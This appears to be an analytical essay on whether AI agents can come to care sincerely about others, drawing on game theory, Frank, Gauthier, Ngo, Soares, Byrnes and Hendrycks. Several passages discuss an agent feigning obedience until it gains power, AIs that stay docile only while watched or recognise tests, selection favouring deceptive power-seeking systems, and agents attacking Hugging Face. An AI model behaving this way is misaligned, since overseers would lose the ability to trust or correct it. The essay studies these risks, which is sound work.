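When an environment does reward cooperation, an agent could cooperate because it values its partner's welfare or because it has calculated that cooperation earns more reward. An agent that relies on calculation can get it wrong. Take the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.9, against a grim-trigger partner that sometimes fails to notice a defection. Defecting gains 2 points now but loses 18 points of later reward if the partner notices, so a calculating agent defects whenever it estimates the chance of discovery at below one in nine. If it estimates 10 per cent when the true chance is 30 per cent, it loses 3.4 points on average with each defection. An agent that values its partner enough doesn't make this mistake, but its advantage shrinks as calculating agents get better at estimating the risk.

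The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that even people who calculate their own interests well can do worse than people who feel guilt. In his example, a cook and a manager are considering opening a restaurant together. The cook could take bribes from suppliers and the manager could falsify the accounts, and neither could catch the other. Two calculating people would foresee this and never open the restaurant, but two people who would feel too guilty to cheat could open it and do well, as long as each could tell that the other would feel that guilt. Frank argued that they often can, because emotions show in blushes, voices and faces, which people find hard to control.

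In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier worked out how accurate this detection has to be. His "straightforward maximiser" always takes the action that benefits it most. His "constrained maximiser" cooperates with anyone it believes is another constrained maximiser, even in a single round where defecting would benefit it more, and defects against everyone else.

Suppose that a fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, it mistakes the other for one of its own kind with probability q and gets exploited, and otherwise both defect. Constrained maximisers earn more on average if

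p / q > (T − P) / (R − P) + (1 − r)(P − S) / (r(R − P))

With the payoffs above and half the population constrained, p must be more than 2.5 times q for constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward ones. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, constrained maximisers earn 1.7 per meeting and straightforward ones 1.4. If the straightforward ones become better mimics and q rises to 0.4, they earn 1.8 and the constrained ones 1.6. When only a tenth of the population is constrained, p must be more than 6.5 times q, so sincere cooperation is hard to establish when few agents practise it.

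The best support for the idea that valuing others could outperform calculation comes from cases where partners reward an agent for its disposition before it acts. When the agent then cooperates, it gives up a gain and expects nothing further. People's behaviour is at least compatible with this. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer suggest from work on economic games that people trust others because of norms as well as self-interest.

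Frank did not expect sincere people to take over completely. Checking partners takes effort, and when nearly everyone is honest, checking is no longer worthwhile, so cheats can prosper again. An agent can also be trustworthy without caring about its partners. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that agents could also form alliances by building a record of honesty, letting others read their minds, or merging with their allies.

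### Telling what another AI will do

In *Writing*, Softmax introduces *Origins of Trust*, an October 2026 essay by David Bloomin and Shear, by saying that every alignment plan ends with AI systems we trust. On Frank's argument, sincerity benefits the sincere only if others can tell who deserves that trust. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that AI agents differ in some ways from those game theorists have traditionally studied, which creates new opportunities and new problems.

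Programs can cooperate by reading each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two programs can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if each cooperates only when the other's code is identical to its own. A player that submits a different program in order to defect loses the other's cooperation. This method detects defectors about as reliably as possible, but it involves no concern for anyone. The program only compares two texts and would never cooperate with a human.

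Neural networks are harder to read. An agent could show its partner one network and run another, so the partner needs a guarantee that the weights it inspects are the ones the agent will use. The partner then has to predict from those weights what the agent will do when it can cheat safely, which nobody can yet do reliably. The agent's developer must also not retrain it after the inspection and before it acts.

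Sincerity also has to be hard to fake. People blush involuntarily, but a language model can write a warm message as easily as a cold one. If developers train models to pass a test of sincerity, they will also reward good imitations.

A partner could test whether an AI agent with frozen weights is trustworthy by copying it and putting the copy in thousands of situations where it could cheat without being caught. The copy's behaviour would be far better evidence than a person's blush, unless the copy could recognise that it was in a test.

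### What training settles on

Even if sincere policies would do better, training might first find one that only pretends. Ngo imagines an agent that has learned over long training to want resources. Its developers then fine-tune it to run a company without hoarding resources for itself. The agent could give up its old goal, or it could infer that it will eventually get more resources if it appears obedient until it has more power. Ngo thinks the pretence is more likely, because it takes only one more inference, whereas giving up the goal means undoing what training reinforced for a very long time.

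Ngo suggests teaching obedience during the long first stage instead. Humans would give instructions inside the simulated world and offer large rewards for following them. The instructions would often conflict with what the agents already wanted. This would not teach care, since an obedient agent helps or harms people according to its orders. It may not teach obedience either, since the agents might follow instructions only as a means to survival and resources, as one commenter objected, for the same reason that the chief executive feigns loyalty.

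Ngo shared the concern but expected timing to help, comparing the difference to introducing a new task 20 per cent of the way through training rather than 99 per cent. Another commenter pointed out that agents would learn to exploit each other's obedience. If everyone obeys a voice from the sky, an agent can get food by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food", so the agents would learn to distrust any instruction in an unfamiliar form.

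Soares argues more generally that niceness is unnatural, meaning that different minds under similar pressures would probably not develop it. Kind ancestors left more descendants, presumably because kindness helped them form alliances, but adopting some of an ally's goals is only one way to form an alliance. Agents that adopted an ally's goals could still differ in how much weight they gave those goals, how long they stayed patient and what kinds of cheating they watched for. If an AI differed from humans in these ways, people might not recognise the result as kindness.

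He also suspects that empathy depends on a shortcut in the human brain. People may model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain is painful. An AI might model people in some other way and predict their pain accurately without being moved by it. Reflection could then remove whatever kindness it had. An AI that helps people only when they are in front of its camera might notice the inconsistency and resolve it either by helping distant people too or by no longer helping anyone.

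One commenter agreed that niceness won't appear by default, but thought it could have a basin of attraction, much as joint hunting does in Stag Hunt. The commenter argued that developers can study the mechanisms that human evolution produced and build something similar, without having to repeat that evolution. An agent that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would then try to preserve its altruism while resolving its inconsistencies. The commenter granted that establishing altruism that firmly is probably difficult.

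The reply is reasonable, and it shows that Soares hasn't ruled out kind AI. But it relies on engineers placing an agent in the basin rather than on agents getting there by living together.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it learns the way the brain does, also puts the agent's design first. He considers the reward function by far the most important thing developers can control. In his view, upbringing can't replace it, because some wolves and chimpanzees raised in loving homes have gone on to maul people. Byrnes accepts that game-theoretic equilibria help explain human cultures and might be useful among AIs if some of them already care about humans, but he denies that an equilibrium could make an AI care if it didn't already.

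The experiments with evolved reward functions fit Byrnes's view, since altruism evolved only when the program's way of grouping or scoring agents favoured it. But his argument mainly concerns AIs that keep learning throughout their lives, whose behaviour would drift towards whatever earns them reward in the real world. A policy that is frozen after training could keep what it learned from its companions. Byrnes also grants that upbringing matters to some extent, because people from very different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life.

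Selection continues after training, because companies and customers keep some AI systems and abandon others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish systems, including ones that deceive people and gain power. Natural selection requires only that systems vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread.

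The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this kind of selection may be closer to domestication. When people with foresight choose which AIs to copy, they can choose docile and obedient ones, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they went feral, meaning reproduced without human supervision and competed freely.

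The example of dogs supports their reply and also fits Byrnes's remark about wolves, because producing a tame animal took breeding as well as a loving home. But breeders can select only for what they observe. Buyers would be as likely to choose an AI that is docile because people are watching it as one that is docile by nature, but only the first would change its behaviour if it escaped human oversight.

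### From co-players to people

An agent that sincerely cared about its co-players might still not care about humans, who would differ from them in many ways. For example, humans think slowly and have no code for other agents to inspect. Gauthier's constrained maximisers cooperate only with those they recognise as similarly disposed, so an AI of that kind might cooperate with other AIs and treat humans as outsiders. The OpenAI agents that took risks for one another while attacking Hugging Face were not considerate towards the company.

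In notes from 2026, Byrnes thinks human sympathy starts from innate detectors for things like faces, voices and ways of walking. It reliably includes family members and excludes bacteria, but people disagree about flies. An AI's sympathy could leave out humans, or it could include teddy bears, leading the AI to spend resources on them that people need. He would therefore build in detectors for humans, perhaps using existing methods for recognising human speech.

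The hopeful reply is that training might give an agent a general concept of another being that can do well or badly. The agent could then apply that concept to humans without further training, just as people can feel sorry for an animal they have never seen. One commenter on Soares's essay thought that many kinds of mind might form a concept like niceness, but that the concept might be specific to environments made up mostly of human minds.

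Experiments with small agents give little evidence of such a general concept. In the food-passing game, homeostatic coupling made the food holder's reward depend on one partner's energy, so the holder had no incentive to feed anyone else.

Developers could instead include humans in the training environment. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* describes multiplayer games with leagues and rankings, in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate. An agent trained this way would depend on humans too, but it would also have a selfish reason to treat them well, since they could help it climb the rankings. To find out whether it cared about them, researchers would have to test how it treated them when it had nothing to gain.

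### A partner with no power

In a hypothetical case, two agents, A and B, meet every day. Helping lowers the helper's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 5, and each has always helped the other. Then B loses the ability to help A, harm A, leave, or tell anyone how A behaves, and A knows that B will never regain it. A's help still raises B's reward by 5.

Even a selfish A had good reason to help while B could respond. Now A loses 1 point a day by helping and gains nothing in return, however patient it is. Repetition, reputation and partner choice no longer give it a reason to continue.

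A calculating reciprocator stops helping. A tit-for-tat player also stops, but only because it doesn't distinguish inability from refusal and so treats B's failure to help as defection. amTFT, the reciprocator that Lerer and Peysakhovich built, would make the same mistake here. It would count the 1 point that B saves each day by not helping as a gain from defecting, and so would repeatedly withdraw its help.

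In Coins, amTFT would spare a paralysed partner. A partner that can't move gains nothing by failing to collect its own coins, so amTFT would have nothing to punish and would keep leaving those coins alone. An agent's kindness to a powerless partner therefore doesn't prove that it cares, since amTFT would act this way only because its rule responds to exploitation.

An agent that gives weight w to B's welfare helps as long as 5w is at least 1, so w has to be at least 0.2. Greater power may make this condition easier to meet. If A became so capable that it gave up only 0.01 by helping, a weight of 0.002 would be enough, so even slight concern would protect B. This is one of the better reasons for optimism about the last of the five claims. However, what A gives up by helping includes whatever else it could have done with the resources. An AI that had uses for all the land and energy it could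 get might give up a great deal by leaving enough for humans.

People look after relatives with advanced dementia, who will never repay them, but they have also enslaved other people and farmed animals when neither could retaliate. Gauthier accepted that his theory leaves animals and people with severe congenital disabilities outside a morality based on mutual advantage. His argument shows how a sincere disposition to cooperate can benefit whoever has it, but the disposition it supports does not protect those with nothing to offer, which would include humans if AIs no longer needed them.

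Byrnes's 2026 notes present this question as a debate between two voices. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, even if that is unlikely. But in the pessimist's view, an AI far more capable than everyone around it could make plans in which getting caught was inconceivable, and might then have nothing to restrain it.

The optimist answers that people also take pride in being honest, and may judge themselves by what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them. Nobody can deceive or brainwash a cartoon character into approving. The optimist also thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for 30 years, though even he did not have absolute power.

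Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can withstand an extreme imbalance of power but appear only under certain conditions. He is wary of building them on the approval of people the AI admires, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He would rather start from something the AI enjoys for its own sake, such as clearing up its own confusion, and have that grow into pride in being truthful with others. He expects this plan to fail, but calls it his favourite because the alternatives look worse to him.

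A test based on the story of A and B would have to ensure that A could never lose its power. Otherwise, A might help the powerless in the hope that others would help it if it became powerless. Some people argue that even a superintelligent AI should treat weaker beings well because it might meet something stronger that would judge it by its record. An AI that acted on this argument would be expecting to benefit, and it would have no reason to continue if it became confident that nothing stronger existed.

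Softmax could reply that humans should never end up in B's position. Agarwal would prefer a world of many limited agents, kept in check by reputation, audits and institutions, to one in which a single AI holds all the power and has to be good. This may well be the safer plan, but it drops the claim that care survives independence and tries to prevent independence instead. It relies on ongoing incentives and works only while the rest of the network can restrain its most powerful member.
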